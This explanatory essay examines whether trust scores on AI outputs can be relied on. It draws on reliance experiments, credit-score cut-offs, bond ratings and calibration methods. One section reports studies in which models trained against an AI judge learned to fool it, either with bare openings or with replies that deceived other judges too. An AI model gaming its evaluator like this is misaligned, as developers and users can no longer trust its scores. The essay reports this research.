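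On questions from the US law school admission test, 80 other people did no better when they saw the AI's predictions with probabilities (47.0% right) than when they saw the predictions alone (48.5%). A written explanation from the AI raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI itself. A logic question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation for mistakes. An explanation of a Polish subsidy date wouldn't help the manager as much, because she can't tell whether the date is right by reasoning about it.

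People may even abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI's advice. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) studied 15 cases, of which the AI got 12 right. Participants' accuracy rose from 53% to 67% after they saw its advice, but would have reached 80% if they had always followed it. More than half of them correctly classified two of the three cases that the AI got wrong, but its advice lowered the group's accuracy on all three.

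Following an AI too often may be a smaller problem than following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which the AI was about as accurate as its users. The users followed it more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. The shortfall in their performance more likely came from poor choices about when to follow it.

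Warnings can help people decide much better if they appear when the AI is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports a study in which 210 people judged whether an AI had picked the right puzzle piece. With the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the AI described the piece precisely and expressed doubt on wrong moves, they accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

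The researchers knew which moves were wrong and had used that knowledge to place the warnings. They also tried placing them based on the AI's own uncertainty, which separated right moves from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. People still deferred to the warnings, but their decisions were no better, and the warnings could do more harm than good.

### When a score helps

A score can improve a decision if it separates right outputs from wrong ones and the person has a better option than accepting the output when the score is low. Zhang's participants could only replace the AI's answer with their own guess, which was usually worse. The manager is in a stronger position because she can call the ministry if the score on the subsidy date is low.

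The benefit of a score then depends on how well people can check the output. Villavicencio's participants could also look things up, but the questions were hard for people without medical training. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got only half the answers right. A company can expect more from a score on invoice totals, which anyone can compare with the invoice, than from a score on a demand forecast.

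In Villavicencio's study, people with scores took about as long as people without them. Much of a score's appeal to the manager is that it could save time, even without improving accuracy, by letting people skip checks on reliable outputs.

### From crowdworkers to managers and doctors

Most of these experiments paid members of the public to make dozens of quick decisions about strangers' incomes or city photographs. A manager or analyst usually knows more about the subject, has more at stake and can ask a colleague. Those differences could make a score more useful, because specialists are more likely to be right where the AI is wrong. But there is little evidence from professionals. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a study of Danish primary care physicians, notes that little is known about how experts weigh AI signals against the tools they already use.

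Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports an experiment where radiologists and other physicians made diagnoses with an AI. They were right 85% to 93% of the time when its advice was right, depending on the kind of explanation it gave, but only 24% to 26% of the time when its advice was wrong. Some of this gap may exist because the AI made its mistakes on harder cases, which the doctors might have got wrong without it. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, physicians with less expertise in the task over-relied on the AI more. The manager is more like these less expert physicians if she knows a lot about bikes but almost nothing about Polish subsidy law.

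Results from the public may not predict even the direction of an effect on professionals. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes research on diagnosing skin conditions in which AI explanations affected clinicians and lay people differently. Even among clinicians, results vary. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that AI tools improved clinicians' decisions only some of the time.

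The experiments differ from office work in two other ways that probably matter more than who took part. One is the rate of errors. The AIs in the crowdworker studies were wrong in about a tenth to a half of cases, so participants saw mistakes fairly often. Users of a product that is wrong once in 50 outputs are likely to watch it less closely, as people did with steadily reliable automation in the flight simulators.

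The other difference is what the AI's answer is for. Crowdworkers had to predict the same thing as the AI, such as whether someone earned more than $80,000, and the researchers could mark each decision right or wrong. The manager has to decide whether to open an office, and the report's 20 claims are only part of what she considers. She could reject a correct growth figure and still make a good decision, or accept 20 correct claims and make a bad one. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) warns that studies of AI support for doctors can fall into a "trap" if they define success by whether people trust and rely on the AI appropriately. To find out whether a score helps managers, a company would have to give it to some of them and not others, then compare how many errors affected their decisions and what those errors cost.

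## What does credit scoring show about a number that becomes a cut-off and a target?

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay a loan. Lenders have used such scores for decades and can check them against records of who eventually repaid. Few companies that print trust scores on AI outputs have such records. Lenders' experience shows that the same score can come to indicate a different chance of repayment when the economy changes, when lenders stop looking closely at applicants above a cut-off, or when someone has a reason to raise the score.

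### Turning odds into points

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several attributes and adds them up. As *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains, a model then converts the total into an estimated probability of default, and the lender usually bases its decision on that probability.

The builders of a scorecard have to define the event it predicts. In *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025) counted a loan as good if it was at least 18 months old and had never been more than 30 days overdue. They counted a loan as bad if it went 60 days overdue in its first 18 months or if the lender wrote it off.

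Lenders often work with odds, which here means the number of good loans for each bad one. The usual way to turn odds into a score is

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

factor = points to double the odds / ln 2

The lender chooses what odds a given score should stand for and how many extra points should double those odds. Suppose 600 means 30 good loans for each bad one, and 20 points double the odds. The factor is 20 / 0.693, or 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or about 501.9. A score of 620 then means 60 to one. The table also shows what happens if a recession halves everyone's odds.

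| Score | Normal odds | Bad loans | Odds in the recession | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% | 7.5 to 1 | 11.8% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |

The recession doesn't change the ranking, so the score discriminates as well as before. But a score of 620 now corresponds to odds of 30 to one, and a lender that chose 620 because it wanted odds of 60 to one has to raise its cut-off to 640.

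FICO, whose credit score is the most widely used in the US, accepts that the risk at a given score can change. It describes the score as a way to rank borrowers, not as a fixed estimate of risk. The odds of repayment at a given score rose early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments and lenders were helping people with their payments, and later fell back.

The odds can fall by much more than half. According to VantageScore's *How to Correctly Interpret Credit Risk in an Economic Downturn*, default rates in 2008–2010 were 3 to 3.5 times as high as in 2017 for people in the same score band. If default rates rose that much for the loans at 620 in the example, and the odds fell in the same proportion at every score, the lender would have to raise its cut-off by about 33 to 37 points to restore odds of 60 to one.

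Adding points to the cut-off works only if everyone's odds change by the same proportion, and in the pandemic they didn't. Surane's *Fed* describes a Federal Reserve analysis of homeowners who paused their mortgage payments. Their scores rose by an average of 14 points, compared with 7 for other borrowers, because credit reports treated the paused payments as made. Some homeowners therefore overtook others in the ranking while their payments were paused. The errors also varied by product. According to Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*, credit cards and personal loans opened in mid-2021 performed as if the borrowers' scores had been 25 points lower, and car loans as if they had been 10 points lower.

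A score can also be wrong from the start if the odds used to calculate it are wrong. Sinay and colleagues had a machine-learning model that gave each loan a raw number between 0 and 1, much like a trust score. They sorted about 20,000 loans that the model had not trained on into 20 groups by raw score, worked out the odds in each group, and fitted both a straight line and a curve to the results. They wanted a score of 650 to mean odds of 4.7 to one, but loans scoring close to 650 had odds of 6.6 to one with the straight line and 4.3 to one with the curve.

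The same arithmetic gives an idea of how far off a trust score could be for the manager. In her company's archive, 57 reports on Germany were flawless and 3 were not, which is odds of 19 to one. Of the reports on smaller markets, 13 were flawless and 27 were not, which is odds of about 0.5 to one. These odds are 106 points apart on the lender's scale, so a lender would consider it a large error if a product gave both groups the same scores.

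### Loans on either side of 620

In the mid-1990s Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-sponsored companies that buy much of America's mortgage debt, told lenders to be wary of borrowers with FICO scores below 620. Nothing about a borrower changes suddenly at that score, so if lenders treated everyone alike, borrowers with a score of 621 should default very slightly less often than those with 619.

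*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) studied more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Some were "low-documentation" loans, for which the borrower gave little or no proof of income or assets. Among these, borrowers with credit scores just above 620 were 10–25% more likely to default within about two years than those just below. The average default rate was around 5%, so the gap was about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Interest rates, deposits and neighbourhood incomes were much the same for both groups.

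Keys and colleagues blame securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans and somebody bundles them into securities for investors. The investors saw the credit score and the terms of the loan, but not what a loan officer might learn by asking whether the borrower's job was secure. There were about twice as many securitised low-documentation loans just above 620 as just below, which Keys and colleagues take as a sign that loans above the line were easier to sell. A lender that expected to sell a loan had less reason to ask questions whose answers the buyer would never see. Loans with full documentation showed no clear gap in defaults at their own cut-off of 600, perhaps because the paperwork already contained most of what a lender needed to know.

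Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, think lenders were following instructions when they applied credit-score cut-offs. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give borrowers with scores above 660 a "basic" review, those between 620 and 660 a "comprehensive" one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also built the cut-offs into the software most lenders used to process applications, including those for loans the lender meant to keep rather than sell.

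Such a rule can produce a jump in defaults even if the lender is careful and bears every loss itself. Take 100 borrowers with the same score, of whom five will default and repay nothing. Suppose a detailed review costs 1% of the loan and catches one defaulter in five. Reviewing all 100 costs as much as one loan and prevents the loss of one loan, so the lender breaks even. It will therefore review borrowers with slightly lower scores and approve those with slightly higher scores without review. Just below this cut-off, review removes one of the five defaulters, leaving four defaults among 99 loans (4.0%), compared with 5% just above it. The default rate is about a quarter higher just above the cut-off.

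Bubb and Kaufman tested the two explanations using data that included loans the lenders had kept. For loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from a base of 23.2%. But the share of loans that lenders sold fell by 0.6 points.

Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and loans for private investors, and so hid a rise in the second. They also pointed to Georgia and New Jersey, where the gap at 620 shrank when new lending laws made loans harder to sell for a while. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answered that the markets weren't separate, because 18% of the loans in their sample had passed between the two kinds of buyer. They added that the state laws aimed to reduce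 defaults directly. The cut-off also kept growing until at least 2010, although the private market had collapsed in 2008.

Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger argument about 620. The jump there is poor evidence that selling loans made lenders careless, although it doesn't show that selling them was harmless. More important for anyone who sets a cut-off, both sides agree that lenders looked less closely at people above the line and that the loans just above it turned out worse than the loans just below.

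The same would happen to the manager's company if it checked every report with a trust score below 90 and accepted the rest. Suppose 6% of reports scoring 89 and 5% of those scoring 90 contain an error, and checking catches four out of five errors. Managers would then receive errors in 1.2% of the reports scoring 89 and 5% of those scoring 90. A company that counted only the errors that reached its managers might wrongly conclude that the score ranked reports backwards.

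### What happened when lenders worked to the score

Securitisation may have done more damage away from the 620 cut-off. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) built a default model like those rating agencies used. It used the credit score, the loan's size relative to the house's value, the interest rate and a few other recorded facts to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. They fitted it to high-risk mortgages made in 1997–2000, when lenders sold a smaller share of such loans than they did later, and then applied it to later loans.

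It predicted far too few defaults. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the model missed more than half of that, 7.8 percentage points. The average error grew to 14.7 points for loans made in 2005 and 25.5 points for those from 2006. Refitting the model each year with the latest data helped, but the refitted model still missed 15.1 points for the 2006 loans.

Rajan and colleagues' explanation is that borrowers had changed in ways the recorded facts didn't show. Imagine two applicants who both score 610 and want to borrow 90% of the value of a house. One has a steady job. The other expects to lose his, and a valuer has inflated the price of his house. A lender that kept its loans had reason to find this out and turn the second applicant away, but one that sold its loans could approve both, because the two loans looked identical to the buyer. A model fitted to the earlier loans,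 which had mostly gone to people like the first applicant, would therefore underestimate defaults once lenders approved more people like the second.

The way lenders set interest rates supports this. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates, so lenders must have based them largely on other things. By 2006 the figure was almost 50%. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) concludes that lenders came to set rates using only what they reported to investors.

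House prices were also falling by the time many of the later loans went bad. Rajan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan, which lenders could not have known in advance. About half the error remained. The model also underpredicted defaults on loans made in 2001–2004, even though prices were rising for most of the period covering those loans. For low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, when lenders sold fewer of them, a model fitted to slightly earlier loans had an average error close to zero.

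Raising the cut-off, as a lender can do in a recession, wouldn't have been enough here. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, about whom the unrecorded information mattered most. The predictions also became worse at separating loans that would default from loans that wouldn't, so the ranking was less accurate as well as the percentages. Meanwhile, the average credit score of low-documentation borrowers rose from 630 in 2001 to 655 in 2006, according to Keys and colleagues, so the loans appeared to be getting safer when judged by the score alone.

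Economists call this kind of failure the Lucas critique. A relationship that held in old data can break down when people change their behaviour, and they may change it because others have started to rely on that relationship. AI researchers more often cite Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### What a AAA rating left out

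Investors in these mortgages relied on a second score, the bond rating. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds on a scale that starts at AAA, the safest. They used the same letters for securities made from pools of loans. Coval, Jurek and Stafford say in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2008) that this created an "illusion of comparability" with ordinary company bonds. About 60% of these securities worldwide were rated AAA, compared with fewer than 1% of company bonds.

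Coval and colleagues use a small example to show how risky loans could produce a AAA security. An issuer pools two bonds that each pay $1 or nothing and each have a 10% chance of default, then sells two securities backed by the pool. The junior security takes the first dollar of losses, so the senior one fails only if both bonds default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are independent. If the bonds always default together, it is 10%, and the senior security is no safer than either original bond.

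The senior security's risk therefore depends on how strongly the defaults are correlated. With a correlation of only 0.2, the chance that both bonds default is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 2.8%. This is the same formula that gave the share of false claims that two AI models both accept. The senior security is then almost three times as likely to fail as it would be with independent defaults, though neither bond has become riskier. Agencies that rated one company at a time had never needed to estimate this correlation. Real securities contained many more loans, and some pooled the junior parts of earlier pools, which magnified any mistake.

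A rating also didn't show whether a default was more likely in good times or bad. A company might fail in a good year because of a bad product, but a senior claim on thousands of mortgages fails mainly when many borrowers stop paying at once, which is when investors are also losing money on their other investments. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should have demanded much higher returns on these securities than on company bonds with the same rating.

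In 2007 Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA ratings it had given to securities built from other pools of mortgages, car loans and card debt. Of 30 such AAA securities that the bank Merrill Lynch sold that year, 27 were later downgraded to junk.

Two AI products with the same trust score could differ in a similar way. Suppose that, for each product, 95% of the reports it scores 95 are correct. The first product makes scattered mistakes, while the second is wrong only when a statistics website it relies on publishes a faulty table, and then it is wrong in every report that uses the table. A manager who reads one report faces the same risk with either product, but the second is more dangerous for a company that bases its whole plan for central Europe on ten reports, and the score doesn't show this difference.

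### Who pays for the rating

In 1974, S&P switched from charging the investors who read its ratings to charging the companies whose bonds it rated, as Moody's had done in 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterward. They rose only for bonds with more at stake, namely those likely to bring in higher fees and those of lower quality.

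That is good evidence about 1974, because Moody's provides a benchmark for the same bonds, but it doesn't show that charging readers always makes a rating stricter. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors, and found no consistent advantage for either model. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors can want generous ratings too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Rules often let an institution hold a risky bond more cheaply if the bond's rating is high enough, so an investor who wants the extra interest benefits from the upgrade.

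A company that issues bonds can also shop around among the agencies. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* reports that new bonds were more likely to have ratings from agencies that were generous to that particular company, and that issuers often held back a less favourable rating until they had sold the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings defaulted more often. Investors partly allowed for this by demanding more interest. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out in *Credit Rating Crisis 2009* that more than 80% of mortgage securities had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping probably explains only part of what went wrong. They put more of the blame on models that ignored how a weak economy makes many borrowers default together.

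The company that sells an AI report-writer usually chooses which trust score to show and pays for it. It can try several scoring methods on its own reports and adopt the most flattering one, without changing the reports or lying outright. The manager would need to know which other methods the company had tried.

### When an AI system works to please a judge

It's hard for a borrower to target a credit score. Keys and colleagues note that raising one takes about three to six months, and FICO doesn't publish its formula. But an AI system can write a report, get a score from an AI judge, and try again within minutes. Developers also deliberately train models this way, by rewarding answers the judge scores highly.

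*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was trained using another model as its judge. The judge had the correct answer to each problem and only had to decide whether the model's reply matched it. During training, the model stopped solving problems and learned to write only short openings, such as a promise to work step by step, which the judge often marked as correct. Other judges the researchers tested, including well-known commercial models, sometimes accepted a reply that contained only a colon.

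A developer could catch replies like these by reading a few of them, but other failures are harder to spot. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that reason before giving a mark with judges that don't. Models trained against the simpler judges soon learned to exploit them. Models trained against the reasoning judges learned to write replies that deceived other judges too, and so got high marks even from a stronger judge that wasn't used in their training. Such marks would normally suggest real improvement, so checking with a second AI judge doesn't always reveal the problem.

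These judges supplied training rewards or benchmark scores, so the experiments don't show how often the scores in commercial products have the same problem. A product should be much safer if its writing model has never trained against the displayed score or a closely related one. But a report-writer can raise some scores even when every claim is judged correctly. If four of the 20 claims in the manager's report lack support, it might get a groundedness rating of 80%. Adding 20 well-sourced sentences about Poland's population and geography would raise the rating to 90%, but the four claims would still be unsupported and the report would take twice as long to read. The lenders did much the same when they paid attention only to what they reported to investors.

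### The best of many drafts

Even a system that never learns from a score can inflate it by writing many drafts and showing only the one that scored highest. Scores contain some random error, so the highest-scoring draft tends to be one whose score is too high.

Suppose a product writes flawless reports on 70% of topics and faulty ones on the other 30%, where it has learned something wrong and repeats it in every draft. A flawless draft has a 60% chance of scoring 95 or more, and a faulty one has a 5% chance. If the luck in each draft's score is independent, the number of drafts has this effect:

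| Drafts per topic | Faulty topics whose best draft scores 95 or more | Reports shown with 95 or more that are flawless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 97% |
| 10 | 40% | 85% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

With one draft, a score of 95 is excellent evidence. With 50 drafts, almost every topic produces a 95, and the manager learns little more than the 70% she could have assumed without a score. The scoring program and the reports it scores are the same in all three rows.

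Choosing the highest-scoring draft can still be worthwhile. If the product got the subsidy date right in some drafts and wrong in others, the highest-scoring draft would be right more often than a random one, though the score would exaggerate the improvement. A vendor could keep the score accurate by measuring how often the *chosen* drafts are right. The score becomes misleading when the vendor measures its accuracy on single drafts and then sells the best of 50.

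People select whole models in the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there. A company that can test many versions and publish only the best result will tend to rank higher than its models deserve, even if every voter is honest.

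### Rules that credit scoring acquired

Lenders in many countries must now give applicants more than a score. In the US, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons, and failing to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. A reason such as "Your debts are high relative to your income" gives the applicant something to check and perhaps correct. The equivalent for the manager would be a note that no source supports the subsidy date, which she could act on far more easily than a score of 62.

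Lenders also have to test their models against what borrowers did. FICO mentions a requirement to validate the models every year, and 2011 guidance from US bank regulators called for validation by people independent of a model's developers. *Borrower Behavior Shifts Impact Credit Score Values*, in Asset Securitization Report, describes how lenders, as a result, raise their minimum score in a downturn and lower it when repayment improves.

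One common check between validations compares today's applicants with those on whom the lender built the scorecard. The population stability index is

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

where e_i is the share of the original applicants in score band i and a_i is the share of today's. If half of the original applicants scored above 620 and 70% of today's do, the index is about 0.17. Lenders commonly look into anything above 0.1. The check is quick because it doesn't require waiting to see who defaults, but for the same reason it can miss a great deal. If a recession halved everyone's odds and the same mix of people kept applying, the index would be zero.

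Only outcomes can show that sort of change, and a cut-off hides some of them. A lender never learns whether the low-scoring applicants it refused would have repaid. A company that checks only low-scoring AI reports won't learn how many of the high-scoring ones were wrong unless it checks some of those too.

European law is also concerned with who really makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described the method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

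The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-634/21, in December 2023. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. The court held that producing the score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges also worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

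In February 2025 the same court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the scoring company had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

Neither ruling covers the manager's report, which is about a market rather than a person. A bank that used AI to read payslips and automatically refused every applicant whose payslip got a trust score below 0.90 would be much closer to SCHUFA's customers. The maker of the score might think of it as advice about a document, but the bank would be using it to decide whom to refuse a loan.

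## How could the score be made honest?

Most ways of making a trust score honest depend on a set of checked outputs, and building that set accounts for most of the cost. A company with one can correct its scores, work out how uncertain they are, or delete doubtful claims from a report until the rest meets a target. It can then choose a cut-off that suits its own costs.

### Printing what the number refers to

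The easiest fix is to print the target event and the comparison group beside the number. The manager's company could replace "Trust score 95" with "Of 40 checked reports on smaller European markets, 13 were entirely correct". She would know that the figure is for whole reports, that the comparison covers countries like Poland, and that she should expect errors.

The label also needs a date and the system's version, because small changes can greatly alter a score. Kim and Kang found that token-based scores changed with the wording of the prompt, and they recommend that researchers publish the full prompt and the rule they used to judge whether answers were correct.

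Choosing the comparison group is harder. A narrow group is more relevant but contains fewer cases. If only four of the 40 reports were about Poland and two of those were correct, the record for Poland would be 50%, but four reports are too few to make that figure reliable. The company should also choose the groups before anyone counts the errors, so that a vendor can't pick the most flattering one.

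### Recalibrating on checked outputs

Recalibration replaces each score with an estimate of how often outputs with that score are right. Suppose the manager's staff check 300 claims from past reports and find that only 72% of those scored 0.9 were right. The last two columns show the corrected scores from two common methods.

| Original score | Claims checked | Right | Share right | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
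|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 28 | 56% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 26 | 52% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 32 | 64% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 72 | 72% | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Here s is the original score, and a and b are the two numbers that best fit the curve to the checked cases. For this table, a is about 3.08 and b is about −1.86. The method needs few checked cases because it estimates only two numbers, but it can't fit a pattern that isn't S-shaped.

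Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It starts from the share of claims that were right at each score and averages neighbouring groups that are out of order. Claims scored 0.6 were right more often than claims scored 0.7, so it merges the two groups and gives both a 54 in 100 chance of being right. It can fit any rising pattern, but with few cases it also fits random variation in the data.

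Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested how many checked cases each recalibration method needs. They used Laya, a model that chooses among options its user defines, such as topics for customer-service messages, and gives each option a probability. On questions with 12 options, its average confidence was about 95%, but only 72% of its answers were right. The best simple method was temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw option scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. It needed only ten checked cases for each type of question. To do nearly as well, Platt scaling needed about 20 and isotonic regression about 80.

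Those figures are probably optimistic, because a language model wrote and labelled all of the test questions, which may have made them more uniform than real work. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, advises against using isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 cases. With enough cases, the choice of method often matters little. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed the calibration error by only 0.01 to 0.03. On maths questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that isotonic regression often reduced the error most.

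Which cases a company corrects together matters more. Laya was overconfident on questions with 12 options and slightly underconfident on those with three to five, so the errors partly cancelled out and the overall expected calibration error was only 0.073. When Khan and Misri applied one correction to all the questions, that figure rose to 0.173. Correcting each question type separately cut the average error across types from 0.143 to 0.073.

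They also tried to accept as many answers as possible while keeping errors to about 10%. With a single cut-off, they accepted 6.9% of answers using the original scores and 46.3% using the corrected scores. But with a separate cut-off for each type of question, they accepted 45.4% using the original scores, so most of the gain came from separating the types. The manager's company should likewise treat Germany and the smaller markets separately.

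A correction also becomes less reliable when the questions or the prompt change. When Khan and Misri tested their correction on a question set that had supplied none of the checked cases, the average error was 0.099 instead of 0.073. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token-based scores under one prompt did not work under another. A company therefore needs new checks whenever the vendor changes the model or the prompt. If each check costs €40, as the phone call about the subsidy did, 300 checks cost €12,000.

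### When recalibration can't help

Recalibration changes the scores' values but can't put them in a better order. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show why this matters for choosing between scores. They had a small Google model answer about 10,700 questions, nearly all of them about a supplied passage. When the model scored its own answers, it used only eight different values. These scores had a low calibration error, 0.07, but barely ranked right answers above wrong ones.

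Alves and Vermeersch also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. Its calibration error was much worse, at 0.22, but its AUROC was about 0.88, the best of any method they tried. A company should prefer the classifier, because recalibration can correct its values but can't make the self-assessed score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found something similar with older kinds of model in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005). After recalibration, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities.

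Training such a classifier takes more checked cases than recalibration does. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat methods that need no training. The best versions require access to the model's internals, which most vendors of commercial models don't provide. Alves and Vermeersch's substitute, which uses only the question, the passage and the answer, had an AUROC of 0.80.

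### A margin of error for the score

A score estimated from a limited number of cases is uncertain. In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) calculate this uncertainty for a composite index that combines a system's accuracy, robustness and explainability. In one example, they simulated an AI agent whose actions are checked once beforehand and once afterward. Each check had its own score, and multiplying the two gave 0.808.

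The margin of error came from a method called the bootstrap. A program drew 300 cases at random from the 300 test cases, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. It did this 2,000 times, and the spread of the results gave a 95% interval of 0.768 to 0.847.

Comparing the interval with a required minimum score gives one of three verdicts. If a company requires at least 0.75, the whole interval is above the minimum and the system passes. If it requires 0.80, the minimum falls inside the interval, so the evidence is inconclusive and a person has to decide. If the whole interval is below the minimum, the system fails.

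The calculation has to account for correlated errors. The two checks used the same test cases, so an unusually easy batch would raise both scores. Treating the checks as independent would give an interval of 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% too narrow. A company that required the lower end to be at least 0.77 would pass a system that should have gone to a person. Sokolov and colleagues also propose a certificate that records the model, the data and the method. In the example, it expires after 90 days.

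That score rates a system, but the manager's company could add a similar margin to its record for a type of report. With 57 of 60 German reports correct, a standard 95% interval runs from about 86% to 98%. For the smaller markets, with 13 of 40 correct, it runs from 20% to 48%. For the four reports on Poland it would run from 15% to 85%, which is too wide to justify a separate score yet.

These intervals account only for chance in which cases the company checked, not for checkers' mistakes or changes to the model since then. Readers may also notice a range without registering how wide it is, as in the experiments with unemployment figures, so a verdict of "undecided" may be more useful to them than the range.

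### Deleting claims until the rest meets a target

Instead of scoring a doubtful report, a program can remove its doubtful parts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set out a way of doing this that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The user chooses a target, such as a 90% chance that everything left in the report is right. The procedure has five steps:

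1. People check every claim in a number of past reports, n.
2. A program gives each of those claims a score. In Mohri and Hashimoto's best version, it generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.
3. For each past report, the program finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim. This is just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim. A flawless report needs no cut-off, so its value is the lowest possible.
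4. The program sorts these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the user will accept.
5. In each new report, it deletes every claim that scores below that cut-off and joins the remaining claims into a text.

The manager's company has 100 checked reports. For a 90% target, α is 0.1, and 101 × 0.9 is 90.9, so the program rounds up and picks the 91st cut-off. Applying that cut-off to the archive would leave 91 reports free of error, including the 70 that had no errors to begin with.

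The guarantee for new reports requires only that a new report be like another draw from the same source as the checked ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. If it holds, the cut-off the new report would need is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the others, so the chance that it is no higher than the 91st is at least 91/101, or just over 90%. This is true even if the claim scores are poor, although the program then has to delete more true claims.

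The number of checked reports limits the targets a company can choose. A 95% target needs at least 19 reports and a 99% target at least 99. With fewer, the program can meet the target only by deleting everything.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Only about a quarter of its short biographies were free of false claims, and deleting about half of all the claims raised that share to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers free of false claims by about 15 percentage points. They had only 50 answers for each kind of task and used half of them to set the cut-off. The results varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a company with so few checked reports could end up well below its target.

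In one biography, of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the program deleted his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. The biography was still useful. A market report without its subsidy date would be much less useful, and the manager might conclude that there was no subsidy. A product could avoid this by listing the deleted claims under a heading such as "Could not confirm", which would also show her what to check.

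### Where the guarantee stops

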